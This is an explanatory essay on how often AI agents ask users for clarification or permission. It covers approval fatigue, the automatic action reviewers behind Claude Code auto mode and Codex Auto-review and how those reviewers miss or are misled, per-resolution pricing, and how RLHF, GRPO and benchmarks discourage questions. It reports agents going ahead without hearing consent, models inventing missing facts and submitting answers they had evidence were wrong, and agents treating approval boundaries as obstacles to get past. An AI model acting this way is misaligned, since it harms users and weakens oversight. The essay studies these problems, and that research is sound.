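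The people who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations, asked for fewer changes and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were most likely to miss an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered, even though the question was about a preference and the error broke a separate requirement. The assistant tailored its recommendations to the answers, and they did fit better, which may explain some of these results. People's general trust in the assistant did not change.

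A company that went by satisfaction ratings alone would therefore have a reason to add questions like these. They were short and came before the work began, while the person was still at the screen, whereas a coding agent's questions often come halfway through a job. Users probably object more to the timing and number of questions than to being asked at all, and permission prompts are both frequent and badly timed.

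### Approval fatigue

Developers can get dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, and they approve nearly all of them. Users approve 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

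The approval rate alone doesn't prove that, because if 97% of the actions are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them. Users' response to plans is more telling. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they push back when a request contains a real decision, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and in each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own production database probably refuse more often.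 The decline is consistent with fatigue, although testers who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

Asking a reviewer this inattentive is hardly worthwhile. Suppose that in the earlier example (a gain of 10 from a wanted action, a loss of 30 from an unwanted one, and a loss of 2 for asking) the user blocks 13.6% of unwanted actions and never blocks a wanted one. Asking is then never the best option, however likely the action is to be unwanted. The agent does better to act when that likelihood is below 25% and to skip the action when it is above. A user who approves a request has still formally given permission, but a reflexive click is weak evidence of what they would have decided had they read the prompt.

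Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, though the sample was not representative. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An action such as deleting data or reading a password file can do harm that never appears in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. They may have used agents more heavily, but the result gives little reason to expect that warnings alone will make people read approval prompts.

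Frustrated users also remove the prompts themselves, so a system that asks too often can end up with less oversight than one that asks rarely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, switch to a mode with no enforced restrictions, and others write rules so broad that they cover almost anything. A "sizable minority" inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run any program it can write in that language. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks.

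### Automatic approval modes

Both companies responded by having a second model review actions in the user's place. Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026, and OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex about a month later.

Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run local commands. In Auto-review mode, any action that would reach outside the sandbox goes to a separate agent, which considers what the user wanted and how much harm the action could do. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustration with 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. They report that, in general, sessions stop for a human about 200 times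 less often than with manual approval.

They use a separate reviewer because the main agent is optimised to complete the user's task, which they say creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome". The reviewer only decides whether the action should go ahead.

Anthropic designed its reviewer to read the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. If the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most Claude apps.

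Anthropic gives both safety and productivity as reasons for asking less often. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so adding their review would have raised the share caught to 89.6%. Teams and companies that adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), though keen adopters may have been more productive anyway. Auto mode also makes it practical to leave Claude working for hours, which is good for both the user and Anthropic's sales.

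Anthropic concedes that switching to automatic review is "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks each action carefully. When it tested an earlier version of its reviewer on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, the reviewer missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. An approval request is supposed to settle whether the user has agreed, and the automatic reviewer is weakest at judging this. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behaviour, but testers found ways to mislead it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

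With both modes, far fewer requests reach a human, even though neither requires the working agent to become more competent. A user who deliberately turns on automatic approval has chosen to delegate some authority. It is harder to say this of someone who saw a notice and kept the new default, though the experiment suggests they may well be safer than they were when clicking through prompts.

### OpenAI's advice to developers

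Developers who build products on a model can also instruct it how often to ask. In 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding* included a sample instruction that began "Do not ask the human to confirm or clarify assumptions". The agent was to choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed, and document it for the user afterwards. The stated reason was that "you can always adjust later", which holds for a variable name but not for a deleted database or a sent email. The guide did advise developers to specify when the agent should check in with the user, but the sample instruction didn't include any such occasions.

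OpenAI's *Model guidance* for the later GPT-5.5 was more selective. It included a sample instruction to prefer making progress, to ask only when the missing information would "materially change the answer or create meaningful risk", and to keep any question narrow. The guide recommended decision rules over words like "always" and "never" for judgment calls such as when to ask. This guidance comes close to the asking rule.

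OpenAI's current guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, still encourages the model to finish tasks. It notes that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. For developers who don't want this, it supplies instructions for the model to "bias towards action", make "reasonable, reversible assumptions", and state those assumptions. But it also lists four occasions when the model should stop: a significant change in the scope of the task, a concrete obstacle, a decision the user needs to resolve, and any irreversible or destructive action.

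This improves on the 2025 sample. Limiting assumptions to reversible ones corrects the earlier reasoning, and the last occasion on the list protects approval requests where they matter most. The third occasion is the weak point, because the model has to judge which decisions belong to the user, and the same guide includes an instruction not to second-guess itself. These are also only samples, so developers can leave out the exceptions, and OpenAI doesn't report how many do.

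The guide also describes a tool that developers can give GPT-6.2 so it can ask the user a question while continuing work that doesn't depend on the answer. With such a tool, the agent in the overnight example could have asked about the date format at 6:20 and spent the night on the rest of the job. Wang and colleagues show that it can be optimal for an agent to ask sooner when it has other useful work to do. They also show that letting agents withdraw questions they have since answered themselves can lead to more questions but a lower total burden.

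### Paying per resolved conversation

In customer service, the decision to involve a human can determine whether the seller of the agent gets paid. Intercom charges businesses 99 cents each time its agent, Fin, resolves a customer's conversation. When Fin launched in 2023, Intercom charged only if the customer confirmed that the answer had worked, according to Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*. Intercom now also counts a resolution when the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. The business therefore pays even when a customer leaves out of frustration. For businesses that use Fin with another company's helpdesk software, the terms set the wait at 24 hours of silence.

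Under Intercom's terms, the company charges nothing if its AI agent, Fin, asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies. So when Fin is unsure which of two products a customer means and the customer is about to leave, Intercom earns 99 cents if Fin guesses but nothing if it asks.

Sellers also earn nothing from most hand-offs. In a hypothetical set of 100 difficult conversations, an agent could pass each one to a person immediately or try to answer first. If it tries to answer first, 30 customers would get what they need, 40 would give up without saying so and 30 would ask for a person. The table shows what the seller would earn under different contracts, at 99 cents for each conversation it can charge for.

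| What the seller charges for | Hands off at once | Tries to answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Every conversation | $99.00 | $99.00 |
| Resolutions, including silence | $0 | $69.30 |
| The same, but 20 of the silent customers return and the seller cancels those charges | $0 | $49.50 |
| Only the 30 real resolutions | $0 | $29.70 |

Trying first can be worthwhile, since 30 people got help without waiting for staff. But under every contract except the first, the seller earns more by trying, even if the other 70 customers lose more than those 30 gain. On 14 April 2026, HubSpot moved from the first kind of contract towards the others by replacing its charge of $1.00 per conversation with 50 cents per resolved conversation. A hand-off used to make no difference to what HubSpot earned from a conversation, but now it loses HubSpot a possible 50 cents.

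Sellers reply that such contracts protect the buyer. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* argues that "our incentives are aligned", because Sierra gets paid only when it completes a task and in most cases charges nothing for an escalated one. Sher writes that Intercom cancels the charge if a customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period, and that Fin by default hands customers to a person if they ask for one or show frustration. Under terms introduced on 18 May 2026, Zendesk also has a language model review each conversation after 72 hours without a follow-up, and counts the conversation against the buyer's paid allowance only if the model judges the request satisfactorily resolved.

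These terms protect businesses from paying for many failures. Zendesk's check, if it is accurate, also stops the seller from earning money when a customer gives up without saying so. But the seller still earns nothing when its agent recognises at once that a customer needs a person. Intercom, however, charges the same 99 cents when Fin completes a procedure that the business has set up to end in a hand-off, and Sierra offers to charge by the conversation for agents that mainly route people. Under those exceptions, the seller has no financial reason to avoid a hand-off.

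None of this proves that any seller withholds hand-offs. Businesses write many of the escalation rules themselves, and they also want few hand-offs because each one takes up staff time. Resolution pricing played no part on Salesforce's own help site, yet its executives told VentureBeat that they were "high fiving" when the agent passed only 1% of conversations to a human. When they read the conversations, they found that the agent had kept trying to help customers who were asking for a person. Salesforce made it easier to reach a person, the rate rose to about 5%, and customer satisfaction went up. At the site's later volume of 45,000 conversations a week, that increase would send about 1,800 more conversations to a human each week. The executives were describing their own product, but they had little reason to invent a case in which the escalation rate was low because the agent deferred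 too little.

A business can also change the asking threshold from day to day. The restaurant-booking company OpenTable uses Salesforce's agents to answer diners and restaurants, and Wang and colleagues report that it can adjust its escalation thresholds when staff are short. If it raises them on a busy evening, the agent will keep a conversation that it would have handed to a person that morning. The asking rule allows for this, since each hand-off then lengthens the wait for everyone else. But the agent can't handle some requests, however busy the staff are. Salesforce's *OpenTable dishes out faster restaurant and diner help with Agentforce* gives the example of a diner who wants missing loyalty points added to an account. During business hours, the agent transfers the diner to a person. After hours, it takes their details and opens a case for staff to follow up the next day, which would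 work equally well on a busy evening.

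## How can training make a model stop asking?

Training affects how readily a model asks questions, before instructions, settings and contracts change how often the finished model does so. Developers can unintentionally train a model to stop asking if the reward doesn't account for what a question achieves.

A language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate example conversations. After that, developers reinforce some of its responses over others, mostly by two methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model towards responses that people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses an automatic check, such as a software test, to set the reward.

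### Comparing single replies

In RLHF, raters usually see a user's message with two possible replies and choose the better one. For example, a user in a public collection of chatbot conversations wrote, "Suggest me places near 72nd St where I can park my car." One reply might list five car parks, and the other might ask which city the user is in. A rater can judge the list at once, but the benefit of the question would appear only in the next reply, which nobody has written yet. Raters therefore tend to choose the list, even if it covers the wrong city.

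*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) describes a mismatch between two objectives. RLHF maximises the expected value of a single reply, but the user cares about the value of the whole conversation. Suppose an immediate list of films meets 40% of a user's requirements, while a question meets none of them but leads to a list that meets 80%. Over two turns, asking is twice as good, but a comparison of first replies gives the question 0 and the immediate list 40. Raters also have to guess what the user wanted, so they may not notice which requirements a confident answer has missed. Judging later turns as well would fix the mismatch, but raters might still overlook missed requirements.

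Even if raters only slightly prefer answers to questions, training can make a model ask much less often. Developers normally penalise the model for moving away from its starting behaviour, and β is the strength of that penalty. If training reached its theoretical optimum, it would multiply the odds of asking by (p / (1 − p))^(1/β), where p is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer the question to the answer. If p is 43% and β is 0.1, which is a common setting for β, the odds fall about 17-fold. A model that used to ask in 20% of such cases would then ask in about 1.5%. If raters instead preferred the question 57% of the time, the model would ask in about 81% of cases.

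The 43% is derived from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) reports that 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones contained a question. So when only one reply in a pair contained a question, that reply was preferred at most 43% of the time. Many of these questions were probably not requests for clarification, and the replies differed in other ways too, so the figure is only a rough guide to how raters treat a useful question.

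### Early evidence from preference training

Shaikh and colleagues also ran the first detailed test of how preference training affects question-asking. They counted three "grounding acts", which people use to check that they understand each other: clarifying questions, follow-up questions that seek more detail, and acknowledgements such as "I understand". They took 100 conversations each from emotional support, language teaching and charity fundraising. For each of the human expert's messages, they gave a model the conversation up to that point and had it write its own version. GPT-4 then classified the results.

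GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was on average 77.5% less likely than the humans to include a grounding act in a message. It never asked for clarification in the emotional-support and fundraising conversations, but human experts rarely did either (in 3% and 0.3% of their messages, respectively). The gap is clearer for follow-up questions, which appeared in 28% of the experts' emotional-support messages and 11% of GPT-3.5's.

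To find the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, and tested ten saved versions from each stage. Training it to imitate example conversations made no clear difference. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler alternative to RLHF that trains directly on paired comparisons. The longer they trained the model with DPO, the less its grounding acts matched those of the human experts (average correlation R = −0.79, or −0.78 for clarifying questions alone). This result is about agreement on when to use each act, so it doesn't show that the model asked fewer questions. The ten versions also came from a single training run, so they are weaker evidence than ten separate experiments.

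A second set of models, based on Llama 7B, had learned from human preferences. Those trained with PPO, the algorithm traditionally used in RLHF, used grounding acts 7.0% less often on average than before preference training, and their agreement with humans fell by 39.0%. With DPO, the falls were 12.1% and 42.5%. After PPO, follow-up questions fell from 15.2% of messages to 12.1%, while clarifying questions rose slightly, from 2.2% to 2.6%. But agreement with humans about when to clarify fell by more than half. The early evidence that training worsens the timing of clarifying questions is therefore clearer than the evidence that it makes them less frequent.

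Herlihy and colleagues studied a stronger model, GPT-4. They estimated that over 23% of a sample of real chatbot requests lacked information essential to a good answer, and found that GPT-4 mostly answered such requests directly. In a test with simulated users who wanted film recommendations, users got no recommendations at the first step if the assistant began with a question, but they got better ones at the second, especially when the request was vague. The simulated users always answered willingly, however. A different system prompt made GPT-4 question vague requests and answer clear ones, so it was able to do both. Herlihy and colleagues conjecture that RLHF caused the default behaviour, but they had no version of GPT-4 from before RLHF to compare.

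### Rewards from an automatic check

Verifiable rewards involve no rater, but they can discourage questions more strongly. Suppose a coding task has an ambiguous requirement, and the model's code passes the tests 30% of the time if it guesses the meaning and 90% of the time if it asks and gets an answer. If the training environment contains only a codebase and some tests, nobody can answer. An attempt that ends with a question then produces no working code and earns a reward of 0, while guessing earns 0.3 on average.

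GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, turns this difference into a change of behaviour. It samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose that of eight attempts, four guess and four ask, and one guess passes. The average reward is 0.125. The successful guess is 0.875 above it, so training makes it more likely. The three failed guesses and the four questions, however sensible, are each 0.125 below it, so training makes them less likely. Added together, the guesses gain 0.5 and the questions lose 0.5.

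Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive the average size of this push when a model has two kinds of response to choose from. Applied to guessing and asking, it is:

(n − 1) × h × (1 − h) × (reward for guessing − reward for asking)

Here n is the number of attempts in the group and h is the chance that the model guesses. With eight attempts and h at one half, the push towards guessing is 7 × 0.25 × 0.3, or about 0.53. If guesses succeeded only 1% of the time, the push would be much smaller but still favour guessing. About 96% of groups with four guesses and four questions would contain no success and change nothing, and the other 4% would reinforce a guess. Training therefore removes questions even when guesses rarely succeed, but it takes longer.

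Training with a simulated user, usually another language model that knows what the task requires, reverses the result. Asking now earns 0.9 minus the designer's penalty for a question, so it earns more than not asking unless the penalty exceeds 0.6. That threshold follows from the asking rule, because the answer cuts the chance of failure by 0.6, from 70% to 10%.

| What happens when the model asks | Asking earns | Guessing earns | Training favours |
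|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers and the attempt ends | 0 | 0.3 | Guessing |
| Nobody answers, but the model can still guess | 0.3 | 0.3 | Neither |
| A simulated user answers at no cost | 0.9 | 0.3 | Asking |
| A simulated user answers at a cost of 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Asking |
| A simulated user answers at a cost of 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Guessing |

An unanswered question does no harm if the model can still guess afterwards, but even a small penalty, such as losing one of a limited number of steps, favours guessing. If only some training tasks have a simulated user, and an unanswered question ends the attempt, a model that can't tell the tasks apart gains from asking only when more than a third of them have a simulated user.

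Adding a simulated user late in training may not bring questions back quickly, because GRPO can reinforce only what the model tries. If the model asks in 1% of attempts by then, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no question. The average push towards asking is about 0.04, compared with 1.05 if it asked half the time. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern with mathematics problems. A model first trained on conversations with inserted questions kept asking throughout reinforcement learning, while a model without that preparation was slow to start asking.

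Training can also reduce questions for a good reason. Suppose success is worth a reward of 1, and the penalty for asking a question brings the expected reward for asking down from 0.9 to 0.6. If practice raises the model's success rate at guessing from 30% to 70%, guessing becomes the better choice, and the model should ask less. But the 70% applies to the training tasks. If the model learned conventions that hold only in those tasks, it may keep guessing for users whose projects follow different ones.

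### Experiments with agents

Training can discourage approval requests even when a simulated user is present to answer them. Suppose the user would always approve the right action, and the reward depends only on the final result. The agent then earns the same reward whether or not it waits for permission, so any disadvantage to waiting favours going ahead without asking.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, measured this effect directly. They trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, to handle retail customer service with a simulated customer, and the reward depended only on whether the shop's database ended up correct. They then tested what the model did when a marker for inaudible speech replaced the customer's "yes". Before training, the model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training with a customer whose replies all came through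 clearly, it went ahead 78% of the time.

The same training raised the agent's success rate with clearly heard customers from 46.7% to 53.9%, but the agent also became far more willing to act without hearing whether the customer agreed. Acting without an answer didn't lower the benchmark score because the hidden reply in this test was always "yes", though a real customer might have said "no".

Requests for information fared better than requests for consent. In a separate run, Bao and colleagues hid about 40% of the customer's sentences throughout training. When a detail such as an order number or address was lost, the agent asked for it in 76% of cases. The reward gives the agent a reason to ask for an address, because the task can fail without the right one. It gives no such reason to ask for consent, because the database looks the same either way. The two results come from agents with different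 training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Training on task success alone does not always make agents ask less. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave a 36-billion-parameter open model vague coding and research tasks, with a simulated user to consult. They scored each session by whether it spared the user effort. An agent failed if it asked something the user couldn't easily answer, or got a vague task wrong without asking anything. This score changed little when task success was the only reward, going from 43.7 to 42.5 on coding and from 37.6 to 39.6 on research.

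In another run, Sun and colleagues removed only the part of the reward that penalised burdensome questions. The agent then asked more and more questions that the user couldn't answer or would have had to do extra work to answer. This fits the numerical example, where any useful answer is worth asking for if asking carries no penalty. The reward can also improve the questions. *SpeakRL* (2025) trained a model to seek missing information, and the model's questions went from short and vague to longer and more specific.

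Training can make a model ask fewer questions even when the reward favours asking. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to work out which item was meant by a scripted shopper, who always replied truthfully. The model first learned from worked examples when to ask. They then trained it with GRPO five times from different random starting points, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and −0.1 for each question. The model kept asking questions in all five runs, but in one run, after about 8,000 episodes, it stopped asking a second question. By the end of that run, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three.

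The model gained nothing by stopping its questions early. With two items left, a guess is worth 0 on average, while one more question that settles the choice is worth 0.9. Khebour and Krishnaswamy point out that GRPO gives every turn in an episode the same credit, so a useful question and a redundant one in the same conversation get equal reinforcement. Fewer than one in ten training episodes needed more than one question, which also gave the model few chances to unlearn stopping too soon.

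The largest measured drop is in a related behaviour, admitting that a problem can't be solved. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models on competition mathematics, with answers checked automatically. "I don't know" received no reward, because every problem had a solution. On problems made unsolvable, for example by deleting a key fact, training cut the rate at which models declined to answer by more than 80% in some cases, and left most models' rates close to zero. The models instead invented the missing fact and solved the resulting problem.

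When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those, three of the models learned to decline most unsolvable problems, with a small loss of accuracy elsewhere. The fourth and smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely improved on the mathematics. A model that can't recognise an unsolvable problem would earn at most 0.1 on average by always declining, so guessing would usually earn more, which may explain the smallest model's result. None of the four could ask anyone for the missing fact, so the experiment shows how a reward can suppress admissions of ignorance, but it does not measure questions to a user.

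### How far this applies to frontier models

There is little public evidence on frontier models, the most capable models at any time. The experiments above, which show that preference training can worsen the timing of questions and that automatic rewards can suppress confirmation requests, used small and medium-sized open models. No developer seems to have published how often a frontier model asks before and after reinforcement learning on the same tasks. It is reasonable to infer that the same incentives affect frontier models, but developers can also train with simulated users, penalties for unauthorised actions or examples of good questions, and outsiders rarely know which of these they use. OpenAI did cite this kind of pressure when it gave Codex a separate reviewer.

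Comparisons between finished models are hard to interpret. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) gave models incomplete or mistaken requests about images. OpenAI's o3, then a leading reasoning model, chose to ask a question in only 13.76% of cases. When it asked, it identified the problem 98.88% of the time, compared with 22.28% when it answered directly. A much smaller open model, InternVL2.5-8B, asked in 91.13% of cases and did better overall. Reinforcement learning may have made o3 ask less often, but the two models differ in too many ways to tell. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), by contrast, a newer reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 8B, asked 354 questions and the older Llama 2 13B asked 276.

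Some results suggest that a model can stop asking while still detecting that something is wrong. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) found that reasoning models asked for missing information only about half the time, even when the prompt explicitly encouraged it, yet their questions were usually accurate. Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded a model for making an unproven claim that was sometimes false, until it made the claim almost every time. A simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activity before this training could still identify the true answer afterwards.

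In other cases the model seems unable to tell which information is missing. When Bao and colleagues had their trained 4B agents list the booking details a customer had not yet provided, the agents flagged 62 to 65% of the details marked as missing, but also 53 to 58% of those the customer had already given. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, flagged 75% of the missing details and only 2% of the others. Bao and colleagues also gave a 4B agent a small bonus whenever it asked for missing information or otherwise tried to repair a gap in the conversation. After 40 more training steps, the agent did so about as often as one trained without the bonus, and its success on new tasks did not measurably improve. The bonus changed how attempts compared with each other in only 6.6% of groups, so GRPO had little to reinforce.

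## What do benchmarks reward when a task is unclear?

Developers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed method of marking. A benchmark can discourage models from asking questions even if nobody trains on it, because a developer choosing between two versions of a model will tend to release the one with the higher score.

Each task in SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, gives the agent a real problem report from a software project and the project's code. The agent changes the code and passes if the project's tests then succeed. Suppose a report says that a connection should time out "after a reasonable period", and the tests expect 30 seconds. An agent that happens to pick 30 passes, while one that stops to ask fails, just as an unanswered question earns no reward in training.

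In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) criticize SWE-bench and several similar tests for giving the same score to an agent that would guess at a missing requirement and one that would ask. This happens because most of the tasks come with complete instructions and only the result counts. A high score is still good evidence of coding skill, and working without questions is right when the instructions are complete. But the score doesn't show what the agent does when they are incomplete.

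Newer benchmarks have longer tasks but often still reward working without human help. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tests whether agents can finish 32 everyday projects "without further human intervention". The projects can take thousands of steps across 70 simulated web applications, and each project has an average of 195 marking criteria. The strongest model fully completed 38.5% of the subtasks, and no model completed a whole project. Many real users would welcome a question or two during tasks this long.

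### Why right-or-wrong marking favours guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show how scoring can reward guessing on factual questions. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, an answer with probability p of being right earns p on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is better however small p is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench, use right-or-wrong marking and give no credit for "I don't know".

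Suppose two models can each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, the first model responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and is right one time in five. The second model scores 76 to the first model's 70, although it gave 24 wrong answers and the first gave none.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. An answer then earns, on average:

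p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know" exactly when the model's chance of being right is above the threshold. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. With a 3-point penalty, the guessing model in the example gains 6 points from its correct guesses and loses 72 from its wrong ones, so its score falls to 4 while the honest model stays at 70.

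Kalai and colleagues want each question to state its threshold, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers and nobody has to agree on one correct penalty. They also want the main benchmarks to adopt this rule. They argue that a separate test of honesty will have little influence while the leaderboards developers care about reward guessing.

The penalty makes it worthwhile to admit ignorance, but a question still earns nothing unless the benchmark supplies someone to answer it. If a reply lets the model succeed but asking loses it c points, asking scores better on average than answering at once when the chance of error is above c(1 − t). With c at 0.1, that threshold is 10% under ordinary marking and 2.5% when t is 0.75, so the penalty would reward asking in more cases.

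Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out cases where the model can't tell from the prompt what the user meant. Their example is a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Clarifying questions are most useful in these cases.

### HiL-Bench

HiL-Bench gives the agent someone to ask. Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI, which sells training data and tests for AI models, started with 300 tasks that leading models could usually do. They took 150 coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, and 150 tasks from BIRD, in which the agent answers a plain-English question by writing a database query. Human annotators then inserted three to five gaps into each task, 1,131 in all.

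In 42% of the gaps, information is missing. One question asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Another 36% are ambiguities, such as which countries belong to the Middle East. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names schools in southern California.

Agents usually have to start work before they can notice a gap in the task description. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 11% of the gaps in a database task when it could read the description but not look at the database. With full access, it asked questions about 61% of them.

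The annotators also made the gaps practically impossible to guess. They rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as three retries. They accepted a task only if the models failed it at least 95% of the time when they could not ask, and at least one model passed it nearly 90% of the time when told everything.

Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, answers the agent's questions in place of a human. It compares each question with a list of the gaps in the task. The agent receives the stored answer if its question targets one of those gaps, and the words "irrelevant question" otherwise.

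Trinh and colleagues score the questions by recall and precision. Recall is the share of the gaps that the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that hit a gap. They combine the two in a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is low if either recall or precision is low. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has 80% recall and 8% precision. The ordinary average of the two is 44%, but the agent's Ask-F1 is only 14.5%.

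In the results below, a model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model and type of task | Passed when told everything | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
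| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coding | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4, coding | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, coding | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

The models had the skill to do most of these tasks but did not get the information they needed. When they had to ask for it, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 90.7% to 39.3% on database tasks, GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%, and every model passed fewer than a tenth of the coding tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models fill gaps in coding tasks with plausible conventions because they know so much about ordinary software practice, whereas they can more easily recognise that a business term in a database is undefined.

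The pass rates understate how well the models asked, because missing a single gap fails the task. If Claude had an independent 61.2% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it would find all four in 14% of attempts. At least one of three attempts would then succeed 36% of the time, close to the 39.3% it achieved. The same calculation gives GPT-5.4 less than 1%, well below its actual 17.3%, so its successful questions were probably concentrated in certain tasks.

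Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed attempts. The GPT models mostly acted on mistaken beliefs, and being able to ask questions changed little. In one case, GPT-5.4 read that the database had no "economic_resilience" column, then wrote a query that used it. GPT-5.4 asked 1.7 questions per database task, although the average task had four gaps.

Claude was more likely to notice that something was wrong. When it could not ask, it had evidence that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway in 9 of the 20 failures that involved pursuing the wrong goal or making something up. When it could ask, this still happened in 8 of 20. These numbers are small, but they suggest that noticing a problem and acting on it are separate skills.

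Gemini asked the most questions on database tasks, 6.6 per task, and many were too broad to address the missing information. Asking still helped it get started, as the classified failures in which it never ran the query it needed fell from 28 to 3.

### Training on the benchmark

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better questions. It received a reward of 0.3 for each question that found a new gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it received a further reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. None of the reward depended on whether it completed the task.

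On 30 test tasks of each type, recall, precision and the pass rate all improved. Because training did not reward the model for passing, the higher pass rate is good evidence that a lack of information had been limiting its performance. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in coding tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty that it could not resolve itself. It may also have learned that there is always something to ask about, since every training and test task had at least three gaps. The reward would encourage this. In a task with four gaps, a question that addresses a new gap earns 0.3 immediately and another 0.25 at the end, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of addressing a new gap is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. A model that followed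 this rule could ask five useless questions for every useful one. The improved precision suggests that the trained model did better than that, but only a test on tasks with no gaps would show whether it had also learned when not to ask.

### How far to trust HiL-Bench

None of the HiL-Bench scores measure whether an agent refrains from asking questions when none are needed. The precision penalty discourages pointless questions, but only in tasks that also require several useful ones. An agent that asked four well-aimed questions about every task would do well on the benchmark but exasperate a user whose instructions were complete.

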